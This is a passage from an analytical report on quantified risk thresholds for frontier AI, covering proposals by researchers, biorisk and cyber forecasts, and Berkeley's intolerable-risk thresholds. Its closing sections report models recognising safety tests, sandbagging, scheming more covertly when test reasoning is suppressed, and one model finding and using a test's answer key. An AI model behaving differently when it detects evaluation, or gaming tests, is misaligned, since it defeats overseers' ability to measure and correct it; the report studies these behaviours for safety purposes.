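The wording of the promise probably also mattered. Companies and ministers made their promises in the same week and set the same summit as their target. Each company had to publish its own document, so journalists and watchdogs could list those that had not. The ministers, however, promised to work together on proposals, so no single government could be blamed when no proposal was adopted.

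Officials may also have been reluctant to put a number on acceptable deaths. Britain's nuclear regulator does this routinely, but it has a settled legal duty and decades of practice to rely on. A minister who proposed letting AI companies raise the annual chance of a mass killing by 1 in 5,000 would have to defend the figure without either.

The scientific explanation seems the weakest of these, since governments did not agree even on the kind of capability threshold companies were already using. The European Union, which had also signed in Seoul, did not have to wait for the other signatories, because its AI Act gave it legal power over developers that sell in Europe. It went on to write its own rules on acceptable risk.

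## Proposals to state acceptable risk as a probability of harm

Governments have not chosen a number for acceptable AI risk, but researchers have worked out how to state one, and a few people have suggested figures. Koessler and colleagues gave the fullest early account in 2024. In their sample threshold, an AI system must not add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage. They did not give values for X and Y because their main concern was how a company should use such a limit.

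### Direct and indirect use of a limit

A company uses a risk threshold directly if it estimates the risk from a model and releases the model only if the estimate is below the threshold. It uses the risk threshold indirectly if it derives a capability threshold from it, as in the earlier pathogen example. The company then tests what its models can do and does not need a new risk estimate for each one.

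A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how the indirect procedure can produce a test that a company could run. The company first sets a risk threshold under which a model may add no more than one percentage point to the annual chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion or more in damage.

Next, it models the paths to that harm. Its analysts estimate that 50 criminal groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that 1 in 5 of them would use the company's model and get past its safeguards. They also estimate that a group that breaks into a large firm's network has a 1 in 20 chance of going on to do that much damage. If the model raises each group's chance of breaking in by *u*, the added risk is about

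50 × 1/5 × *u* × 1/20 = *u*/2 a year.

The company then finds the value of *u* at which the risk reaches the limit. Since *u*/2 = 1/100, *u* is 1/50, or 2 percentage points. The company asks security experts which tasks a model would have to complete unaided to give a group that much help, and uses those tasks as its capability threshold.

The result is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If 250 groups would attempt an attack instead of 50, a model would reach the limit at 0.4 points. Direct use relies on the same estimates, but the company has to make them again for each model, often when a finished product is awaiting release. With indirect use, the company can make them early and publish the result. Outsiders can then check a model against the tasks even if they dispute the estimated number of groups.

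### Why the limit should inform decisions but not determine them

Koessler and colleagues see the main advantage of risk thresholds as being more principled than capability thresholds. People care about a capability because of the harm it could do, and a risk threshold limits that harm. It also helps a company treat different dangers consistently. If the company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a given number of deaths from a pathogen but a 1 in 10 chance of the same number from a cyberattack, it can see that it should move some safety staff to cybersecurity. A company that commits to a number will also find it harder to rationalize a release, but it can still choose the cheapest safeguards that keep it under the limit.

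The main disadvantage of these proposals is that estimates of the probability of harm are unreliable. A strict limit may make them even less reliable, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose inputs that produce a low estimate.

Choosing the number also involves three trade-offs that science cannot settle. The first is between a model's harms and its benefits, since a model that gives terrorists some help might also speed up vaccine research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford, accepts that benefits may sometimes outweigh an increase in risk, but thinks they are still too hard to estimate for reasonable comparisons. The second is whether a company may accept more risk when the next precaution would be very expensive. The third is how cautious a company should be when it is uncertain. A model might pass if the company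 compares the limit with its best estimate of the risk, but fail if it uses a pessimistic estimate.

Koessler and colleagues want companies to define risk thresholds but to base most decisions on capability thresholds derived from them. A risk estimate would inform the decision to release a model but not settle it. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable. They also want regulators to explore risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

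This is a cautious position, and the experts in the OECD survey later took a similar one. Following it would still require companies to do more than they have done, because they would have to publish a probability, even if they seldom used it to make decisions.

### The figures in SaferAI's framework

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, propose in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) that each developer set a "risk tolerance", a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. They prefer to state it as a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as less than an X per cent chance a year of Y million dollars in damage. Where the severity is hard to measure, they accept a description of the harm with a numerical probability.

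Their example of the second kind is a limit of 10 per cent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This fails the test for a quantified acceptable-risk level because it does not state how large the harm is. A broken pump at one waterworks and a national blackout would both count. If the harm is serious, the limit is also very high, since 10 per cent a year compounds to about 65 per cent over a decade.

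The other example has all four elements. It requires a developer to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year, and to pause development if its safeguards cannot achieve that. But Campos and colleagues call the example fictional and do not recommend either figure. The $500 million threshold is hundreds of times smaller than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a company that adopted it would be limiting much more ordinary accidents.

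Campos and colleagues use the numbers to illustrate how a limit could govern a company's daily work. They would translate the risk tolerance into two measurements. A "key risk indicator" tracks the danger, usually through tests of what the model can do, and a "key control indicator" tracks how well the safeguards work. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, needs a particular level of security against theft to keep the risk within the limit.

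Once a company has set the limit and knows how capable its model is, it can work out how strong its safeguards must be. In the earlier cyberattack example, the limit allowed a model to add 2 percentage points to each group's chance of breaking in. If the company stopped nine out of ten of the groups that had been getting past its safeguards, the same limit would allow a model that added 20 points. This handles safeguards better than a bare capability threshold does, because the company can calculate what safeguards a stronger model needs instead of asking a committee whether they are "sufficient".

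Campos and colleagues also compare the tolerance to a budget, which a developer divides among the dangers its models create. A limit on the total risk is stricter than the same limit applied to each danger separately. If a company faced nine independent dangers and allowed a 1 per cent annual chance of each, the chance of at least one occurring in a year would be almost 9 per cent.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until that happens, they want developers to set their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They admit that current methods cannot rigorously show that a set of safeguards keeps risk below a given limit.

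SaferAI has since graded companies on whether they state such a tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades one developer zero on this point, even though the developer already assigned explicit scores to its risks. According to the assessment, the developer could have set a tolerance just by stating which score was too high.

### Russell's limit on the risk of extinction

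Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, suggested in remarks published by PC Gamer that the human race would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million a year as reasonable. He explains the figure in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) by comparison with nuclear power. If an acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, he argues, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

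Extinction is worse than a meltdown, so the limit on it should be stricter, but the comparison does not show how much stricter. Suppose a meltdown would kill 1,000 people. At Russell's limit for meltdowns, the expected toll would be one death every 10,000 years. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so even at 1 in 100 million a year the expected toll would be 80 deaths a year, not counting people who might have been born later. Measured by expected deaths, Russell's limit is much looser for extinction than for meltdowns, even though the probability it allows is very low.

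Russell also calls today's AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Under his limits, that ratio implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of extinction over a century. The heads of several AI companies have estimated the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, so the risk implied by Russell's figures is not especially high by comparison.

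His limit includes a harm, a probability and a period. It passes the test if "too dangerous to allow" counts as the consequence, though he does not describe who would impose the ban or how a developer could earn permission. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each model, each company or all AI together. If it applied to each of 20 companies, their total risk could be 1 in 5 million a year.

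### Starting with words and adding numbers later

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* for the Paris summit. It asked governments to agree first on interim thresholds without probabilities. These would combine a ceiling on training compute with certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping to synthesise biological agents, self-replicating, and altering and improving the model's own code. Where possible, experts would then refine the thresholds into "quantitative benchmarks", which could include probabilities. Later summits would keep revising the thresholds. Each country would create a regulator by the end of 2025 to make sure developers complied.

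CFG drew on *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, its own comparison of nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. The paper points out that experts in radiology and food safety have set interim limits by consensus when they had little experimental data, and argues that an imperfect threshold protects the public better than waiting for certainty.

That argument is sound within its limits, and governments could have adopted the first stage in Paris without settling any dispute about probabilities. But the plan contains no figure for acceptable risk and does not guarantee that governments will set one. A quantitative benchmark could be a score on a virology test. Governments might then complete every stage without deciding what probability of an epidemic is acceptable.

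The table applies the four-part test to these proposals.

| Proposal | Harm of stated size | Maximum probability | Period | Consequence | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues, infrastructure | No | 10% | A year | Put development on hold | Illustration |
| Campos and colleagues, economic damage | $500 million | 1% | A year | Put development on hold | Illustration, described as fictional |
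| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million | A year | Do not allow the system; no procedure given | Seriously proposed |
| CFG | No | None | None | Compliance with a national regulator; no specific response | No figure |

### Expert forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

A probability limit is useful only if someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. Researchers have made the most progress in estimating the risk of biological attacks.

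In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) gained certain abilities. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers.

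| Scenario | Median estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include protection against jailbreaks and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. In that scenario, AI raises the risk by 0.95 percentage points without safeguards and by 0.1 points with them. The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, leaving an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. These figures are differences between medians, so they are only a rough guide to what any single expert believed.

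These estimates are specific enough to compare with a limit. If a regulator had set the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year from the opening example, the risk from AI would be five times that limit even with the safeguards, and the estimates concern a much larger epidemic than the limit does. The result also shows that a developer cannot always meet a limit on its own, because a government has to require screening of DNA orders.

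Most of the experts did not expect AI to pass the virology test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the annual risk had already risen to 1.5 per cent.

### What a laboratory trial did to the forecasts

A good score on a virology test might not make an epidemic five times as likely, because a model can answer questions about an experiment without being able to teach a beginner to carry it out. Active Site, a non-profit, examined this in a randomised trial in 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had several LLMs from that summer, some with their biological safeguards removed.

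The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the actual results.

| Group | Predicted share completing all three core tasks | Actual share |
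|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and LLMs | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The shares come to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the models. But it showed no sign of the large benefit that most respondents expected. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, with a median of 40 per cent for the group with LLMs, compared with the superforecasters' 16 per cent.

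Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions. In the first survey they expected AI to take years longer than it did to master the virology test, and in the second they overestimated how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory. A company that relied on such forecasts could have understated or overstated the risk, depending on which ability it asked about.

The trial improved the estimates somewhat. When Parry and colleagues first asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, the median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. If the limit on this total risk had been 1 in 1,000, a quarter of the respondents would have put the risk at a twentieth of the limit or less, and another quarter at ten times the limit or more. After the respondents saw the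 trial's results and one another's forecasts, the median fell to 0.2 per cent and the range narrowed considerably. Some of that agreement may reflect deference to the group, but the respondents also now had a measurement to reason from.

If a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5 per cent without them, the median respondent would put the outbreak risk at 0.7 per cent, about twice as high as before. A company needs this kind of conversion to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. The completed trial tested models that are now more than a year old, so its reassuring result may not hold for current ones.

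### From a test result to a yearly risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes the conversion explicit. He considers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and leaves out other threats such as anthrax and state weapons programmes. His model combines six estimates:

- how many people have the relevant levels of training;
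- what share of them could synthesise a virus in a laboratory;
- how often the authorities or practical obstacles would stop them;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic;
- how many people such an epidemic would kill.

In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with science, technology, engineering or mathematics degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti estimates that about 3 in 100 million of these graduates would try in a given year without AI's help, and 6 in 100 million with it. On his figures, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected annual deaths rise by 12,000.

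Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's analysis gave somewhat lower figures, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The estimates are reassuringly close for such an obscure quantity, but the reviewers may have anchored on the analysis.

The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between the medians. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the scenario with AI runs from 0.15 per cent to 13 per cent a year, so its lower end equals his central estimate without AI. If a regulator set the limit at 2 per cent, a company could meet it using the central estimate but far exceed it using the upper end of the range. The regulator would have to say in advance which estimate counts, and that choice involves the trade-off over uncertainty that Koessler and colleagues describe.

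Righetti also values the added deaths at about $100 billion a year and suggests that this would meet OpenAI's existing definition of severe harm. That definition does not include a probability, but Righetti accounts for one by counting expected damage per year, and OpenAI could do the same.

### Models of cyber risk

Cyberattacks are easier to study than engineered epidemics because criminals carry them out all the time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it in nine models of cyber risk.

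The researchers first divide an attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, and estimate the risk without AI. Then they use models' scores on two hacking benchmarks to judge how much AI would help with each step. They combine the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, and use repeated random sampling to produce a range for the total risk. They also had language models make some of the estimates and compared these with people's estimates, which matters because expert surveys are slow and companies now release models every few weeks.

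The method's obvious weak point is its use of benchmarks. The Active Site trial showed that a good test score may be a poor guide to what people can do with a model. Benchmarks also stop being useful once a model scores 100 per cent, as Astra did on one test, because they cannot distinguish that model from a more dangerous one.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk modelling for AI remains far behind practice in older industries. They see no settled way to combine evidence from capability tests, usage records, incident reports and studies of how much AI helps people. They also find little research on when to rely on expert opinion for rare disasters with no track record.

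Insurers have faced a similar lack of records. The American government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise could give regulators better estimates of how much a disaster would cost, but they would still need to know how likely one is.

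### Added risk and moving baselines

Koessler and colleagues' sample threshold limits the risk that a model adds, so whether a model meets it depends on what the model is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or competitors' models.

Comparing each model's risk only with that of the previous model can hide a large total increase. Suppose each model a company releases may raise the annual risk of a disaster by no more than 1 in 500. Ten successive models that each raise it by 1 in 1,000 would all pass, but together they would raise it by 1 in 100. European transport regulators, by contrast, require a new system to introduce no more risk than the best existing ones.

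The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, calls this problem "risk creep". Its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also describes a drawback of fixed baselines: they could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The Forum's members had not settled whether to use fixed baselines, or which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable.

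The worry about competition is legitimate but is a poor reason to measure risk against a moving baseline. A company could report its risk against a fixed one, such as OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021, and argue openly that a rival's conduct justifies exceeding the limit. A moving baseline lets the company make the same decision without admitting that the total risk has grown.

### False precision

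The most common objection to numerical limits is that they make guesses look like measurements. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a number can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare very different dangers. Righetti's estimate of about 1 per cent a year, for example, is the middle of a range whose upper end is about 85 times its lower end.

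Defenders of numerical risk thresholds reply that a capability threshold depends on the same judgement but leaves it unstated. Suppose a company will release any model that enables fewer than an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to synthesise influenza and helps them plan an attack. On Righetti's central estimates, a model just under that threshold would raise the annual chance of an epidemic by nearly 0.85 percentage points, or about 1 in 120. On his reviewers' estimates, the increase would be about 1 in 200. By adopting this rule, the company accepts a risk of roughly that size, even if nobody there has calculated it.

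Campos and colleagues argue that a developer implicitly decides how much risk to tolerate when it chooses how strong to make its safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot tell how much risk it has accepted. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) similarly finds that companies often do not state explicitly in their frameworks why they chose a threshold or how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm.

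The reply answers anyone who thinks a threshold in words avoids the judgement, but it does not show that a company will decide better with a number. Nobody can count the people who would attempt a biological attack next year, so a company under pressure to release a model could halve its estimate and nobody could prove the new figure wrong. The indirect approach is more attractive than a direct limit because the decision about a particular model depends on a test that others can check, such as a laboratory trial that an outsider can repeat. The company still has to publish its estimate of the number of attackers.

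Publishing a range would also answer much of the objection. A range of 0.15 to 13 per cent is clearly imprecise, and it would show readers that the decision depends on how cautious the company wants to be.

Numerical risk limits are least useful for loss of control, the danger Russell has in mind. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no historical record from which to estimate its likelihood. Nor can developers measure it with a trial, as they can by giving novices a laboratory and counting how many succeed. A developer could not show that its model's risk of causing extinction was 1 in 100 million a year rather than 1 in 10,000. Russell's limit would therefore mainly place a burden of proof on developers, which none could currently meet. For biological and cyber attacks, trials and past crimes provide at least some of the data needed to estimate risk, so a company could already publish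 a limit, a range of estimates, and the capability threshold it derived from them.

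## Berkeley's recommended thresholds for intolerable risk

In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, five researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommended thresholds for eight kinds of AI risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) works out figures for two dangers. One limits how much a model may help someone attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and the other how well a model may distinguish a safety test from real use.

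The researchers held a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November 2024, published a draft that month, and revised it after an online workshop on 16 December. The participants, who included Stuart Russell, came from companies, universities, governments and civil society groups, but did not necessarily endorse the results.

The November draft covered only capabilities that malicious people could misuse. By February, the researchers had added harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination and the loss of many jobs to automation. The workshops and a draft of the European Union's code of practice had led them to see the cumulative effects of AI in critical areas of life as the most likely source of harm. They also worried that companies would focus on futuristic weapons and neglect the damage that existing models do.

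They define intolerable risk broadly, to include severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", whether the cause is deliberate misuse, a fault or a chain of failures. The criterion about values and norms is hard to apply, since almost any widely used technology changes some norm in a way that somebody dislikes. The Frontier Model Forum's view is narrower: safety frameworks add scrutiny for only the most severe, large-scale risks, and companies handle the rest through their ordinary policies. The scope matters because, in practice, a company's promise to halt covers only the risks in its framework.

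### Thresholds for eight kinds of risk

The table lists the main thresholds that Raman and colleagues recommend, grouped by the information needed to apply them.

| Category | Threshold | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Is substantially more useful than existing sources to someone planning or carrying out an attack | Capability |
| Cyberattacks | Can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks | Capability |
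| Cyberattacks | Changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop | Mixture |
| Model autonomy | Can copy itself, steal its own weights, or substantially speed up AI research | Capability |
| Deception | Can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators | Capability |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm, which faster spread could worsen | Harm |
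| Toxicity | Has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations | Harm |
| Discrimination | Exceeds industry limits on bias in tests and produces substantially unequal outcomes | Mixture |
| Socioeconomic disruption | Can displace many workers without adequate mitigation, leaving large groups with no means to subsist | Mixture |

Testers can check the capability thresholds before a model's release. The harm thresholds are much harder to use in advance, because nobody can observe severe harm from a model's misinformation until it has happened. Yet the researchers want thresholds that prevent harm rather than respond to it. A developer could forecast the harm instead, but it would then need to know what probability is too high, and the table does not specify this.

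The researchers accept that the thresholds are incomplete. Ideally, they write, each would include an explicit risk tolerance and an estimate of likelihood. One template concerns a model that speeds up machine learning by y per cent and raises the likelihood of losing control by z per cent. They give no values for y and z, much as Koessler and colleagues gave none for X and Y.

Crossing some thresholds should halt development or deployment, while crossing others should only trigger stronger risk management. The table does not specify which are which. For misinformation, the researchers would keep a model out of sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, if its accuracy were too uncertain, though the same error rate might be acceptable in advice about house plants.

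### A 25-point increase in an attacker's chances

The threshold for weapons of mass destruction is more exact. A model presents an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- It raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points, assuming that the attacker tries.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another important quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
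- It takes novices at least halfway to expert performance, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points. This rule is for tests that compare novices with experts rather than scoring attacks in the other two ways.

Testers can measure these gains with a trial like Active Site's, except that the two groups plan an attack and experts grade the plans. If the average accuracy score is 30 for the group with only the internet and 50 for the group that also has the model, the gain is 20 points, which is under the threshold.

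The figure of 25 resembles one Anthropic used when it tested Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had a "yellow line" at a 25-point gain in accuracy and a "red line" at the point where a non-expert could perform like an expert. Raman and colleagues call the yellow line a "substantial" lowering of barriers to an attack and the red line a "severe" one. They put the intolerable level at "substantial" so that a developer would have to act well before its model enabled novices to perform like experts.

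The Berkeley researchers want this margin of safety because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and people can add abilities after its release by training it further. A company also cannot recall a model that anyone can download. But the researchers would not set the threshold at the smallest detectable gain, because that would penalize developers for looking hard enough to find small effects.

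If a study finds an average gain of 20 points with a confidence interval from 8 to 32, the true gain could be above or below the threshold. The researchers recommend a larger study whenever the interval includes the threshold.

The three rules can give different answers for the same model. If novices score 40 on a test and experts score 64, the halfway point is 52. A model that raises novices to 54 passes the halfway point, but the gain is only 14 points. A developer that graded attack plans might call this model tolerable, while one that compared novices with experts would call it intolerable. The safest reading is that a model poses intolerable risk if it crosses any one of the three thresholds.

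The margin is also smaller than it looks when attackers start with little chance of success. A model that raised that chance from 1 to 20 per cent would make success twenty times as likely, but the increase of 19 points would still fall short of 25. It would cross the threshold under the halfway rule only if experts succeeded at most 39 per cent of the time.

In Righetti's main scenario for biological attacks, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus, together with AI's help in planning, makes an epidemic several times as likely. By his estimates, then, a threshold of 25 points is not cautious.

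### The same increase with different numbers of attempts

Risk depends on how many people attack as well as on each attacker's chance of success, so a limit on that chance alone does not cap risk. For example, a model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 5 per cent to 30 per cent is exactly on the threshold. For such a model, the table compares a world with one attempt a decade to one with ten attempts a year.

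| Attempts | Expected successes a year without the model | Expected successes a year with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.025, or one extra attack every 40 years |
| Ten a year | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 extra attacks every year |

The model adds 100 times as much risk in the second world, even though its capabilities and its score on the threshold are the same. This calculation assumes that the model does not increase the number of attempts. If it doubled them, as Righetti supposes AI might in his scenario, the added risk would be larger.

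The number of deaths per attack matters too. If a successful attack killed 10 people in the first world and 1,000 in the second, the model would add one death every four years in the first and 2,500 a year in the second.

At these rates, the threshold could also allow far more risk than a strict limit would. The opening example limited the added chance of an attack that kills 1,000 or more people to 1 in 5,000 a year. If every successful attack were that deadly, a 25-point increase with one attempt a decade would add 125 times that limit. The increase would stay within the limit only if attempts occurred less than once every 1,250 years.

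The Berkeley threshold contains part of a quantified acceptable-risk level. It sets a maximum increase in probability for each attempted attack, much as FAA guidance sets a maximum probability for each flight-hour. But nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack, whereas airlines know how many hours their aircraft fly. The threshold also doesn't specify a size of harm, so a chemical attack that kills three people counts the same as an epidemic that kills millions.

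Raman and colleagues avoided using a yearly probability because estimates for rare catastrophes are so uncertain. They cite Gryphon Scientific, a research firm, which estimated that a laboratory accident could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Critics disputed the assumptions behind both figures. This uncertainty is a fair reason to test capabilities instead of relying on a risk estimate, but it doesn't explain why the line should be at 25 points rather than 2 or 50. That choice depends on an assumption about attempts, which a developer or regulator could state openly.

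### Why safeguards and benefits may not count

Under the Seoul commitments, a company may release a dangerous model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Berkeley researchers would apply some thresholds to the model without its safeguards, because they considered almost all safeguards at the time unreliable. Users could get around them with jailbreaks or remove them with further training.

If the cybersecurity threshold worked this way, OpenAI could not have released GPT-6 Astra, however carefully it chose who could use the model's most advanced functions. This rule would be much stricter than any of the companies' own. The case for it is strongest when anyone can download the model, since the developer then loses control of the safeguards, and weaker when the model stays on a company's servers, where the company can monitor users and close accounts. Safeguards for models kept on company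 servers have also improved since 2025. The four firms that attacked Astra's safeguards found no failure that OpenAI considered serious.

"Intolerable risks are absolute," the researchers write, and no benefit can justify accepting one. They recommend that regulators weigh benefits against risks only when the risks are lower.

Refusing to consider benefits is appealing because a company can easily exaggerate the cures its model might discover, and the people who would die in an attack have not agreed to the trade-off. But the refusal is harder to defend when the threshold is set at "substantial" rather than "severe" to leave a margin of safety. A model just over the "substantial" threshold may be some way from causing disaster, and its help with vaccines could save more lives than its help to terrorists would take.

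### Telling a test from real use

The second figure concerns the tests themselves. If a model can detect that it is being tested, it might hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well until its release. A developer could then conclude that the model was far below the weapons threshold when it was above it. Such deception would undermine every other capability threshold.

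Raman and colleagues' main recommended threshold for deception is a model's ability to deceive its evaluators "substantially and persistently". They have high confidence in that principle but no reliable way to detect such deception directly, so they propose testing whether a model can distinguish a test from real use, an ability that a deceptive model would need. Under their proposal, a model that does this correctly at least 60 per cent of the time presents an intolerable risk, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned.

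A model that guesses should be right about half the time, so 60 per cent indicates some real ability. The researchers want developers to check often during training and to stop scaling up a model that reaches 60 per cent. They do not specify how many trials the check needs, which matters because the margin is only 10 points. A model that guesses has a 25 per cent chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 trials right, but only about a 3 per cent chance of getting at least 60 out of 100.

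They have less confidence in this figure and advise regulators to rely mainly on the broader threshold. One problem is that a deceptive model could recognise every test, deliberately answer at random, and pass with a score of 50 per cent.

### How well models recognise tests

Later measurements suggest that many models exceed the threshold. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about where a record came from, and used the share of answers that pointed to a test as its score.

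The researchers report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use (with ties counting as half). A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The researchers also report that Needham and colleagues, in an earlier study of nine leading models in 2025, found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks where the model acted as an agent.

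AUROC is not the percentage of correct answers, but it implies a minimum. With equal numbers of tests and real records, and the best choice of cut-off score, the share that a model sorts correctly is at least

1 − √((1 − AUROC)/2).

For an AUROC of 0.76 this is 65 per cent, and for 0.89 it is 77 per cent. All 12 models could therefore exceed 60 per cent on a balanced set, although someone would have to choose the cut-off for them. The newest model in the study from each of the three companies (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did best, so current models may well do better.

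These results probably overstate how often a model notices a test while it is working, because the models were reading finished records and answering a direct question. Li and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper bound. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. On two sets of tests, GPT-5.4 identified at most 5 per cent of the records as tests when asked about the motive for the interaction, but more than 89 per cent when asked about its origin.

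The UK AI Security Institute found that the result also depends on the test. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a realistic simulation of a coding assistant and had it do the kind of work that the institute's own staff give to Claude. They then showed models a simulated session beside a real one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

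The same models did much better when the simulated work included an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Their responses often described the situation as unusually sensitive. Better simulation may not solve this problem, because testing whether a model would do something terrible requires giving it the chance, and such chances are rare in ordinary work.

Other studies look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects results from Anthropic, which found such signs in about 26 per cent of problems from one coding test, 16 per cent of those from a test of destructive behaviour, and under 1 per cent of real conversations. If a model used these signs to classify an equal mix of tests and real conversations, it would be right about 63 per cent of the time with the first test and 58 per cent with the second.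 The Berkeley threshold falls between these two figures.

Models from outside the leading companies can also recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six openly available models all internally distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compares 15 models and finds that this ability grows predictably with model size.

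### What follows if models are past the line

Taken literally, the 60 per cent rule would have stopped developers from scaling up many of these models unless they had strong evidence of alignment. Developers have since trained more capable ones. They may have ignored a good warning, or the threshold may have been too strict, and there is some evidence for both.

Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model behaves. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which models acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

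The effect on a safety threshold could be large. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, apparently well below a limit of 10 per cent. If recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25 per cent. Running the same test more often would not reveal this, so testers have to compare the model's behaviour in situations that look like tests with its behaviour in situations that look real.

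A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they studied, including the two that most often mentioned the possibility of a test. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident nobody would catch it.

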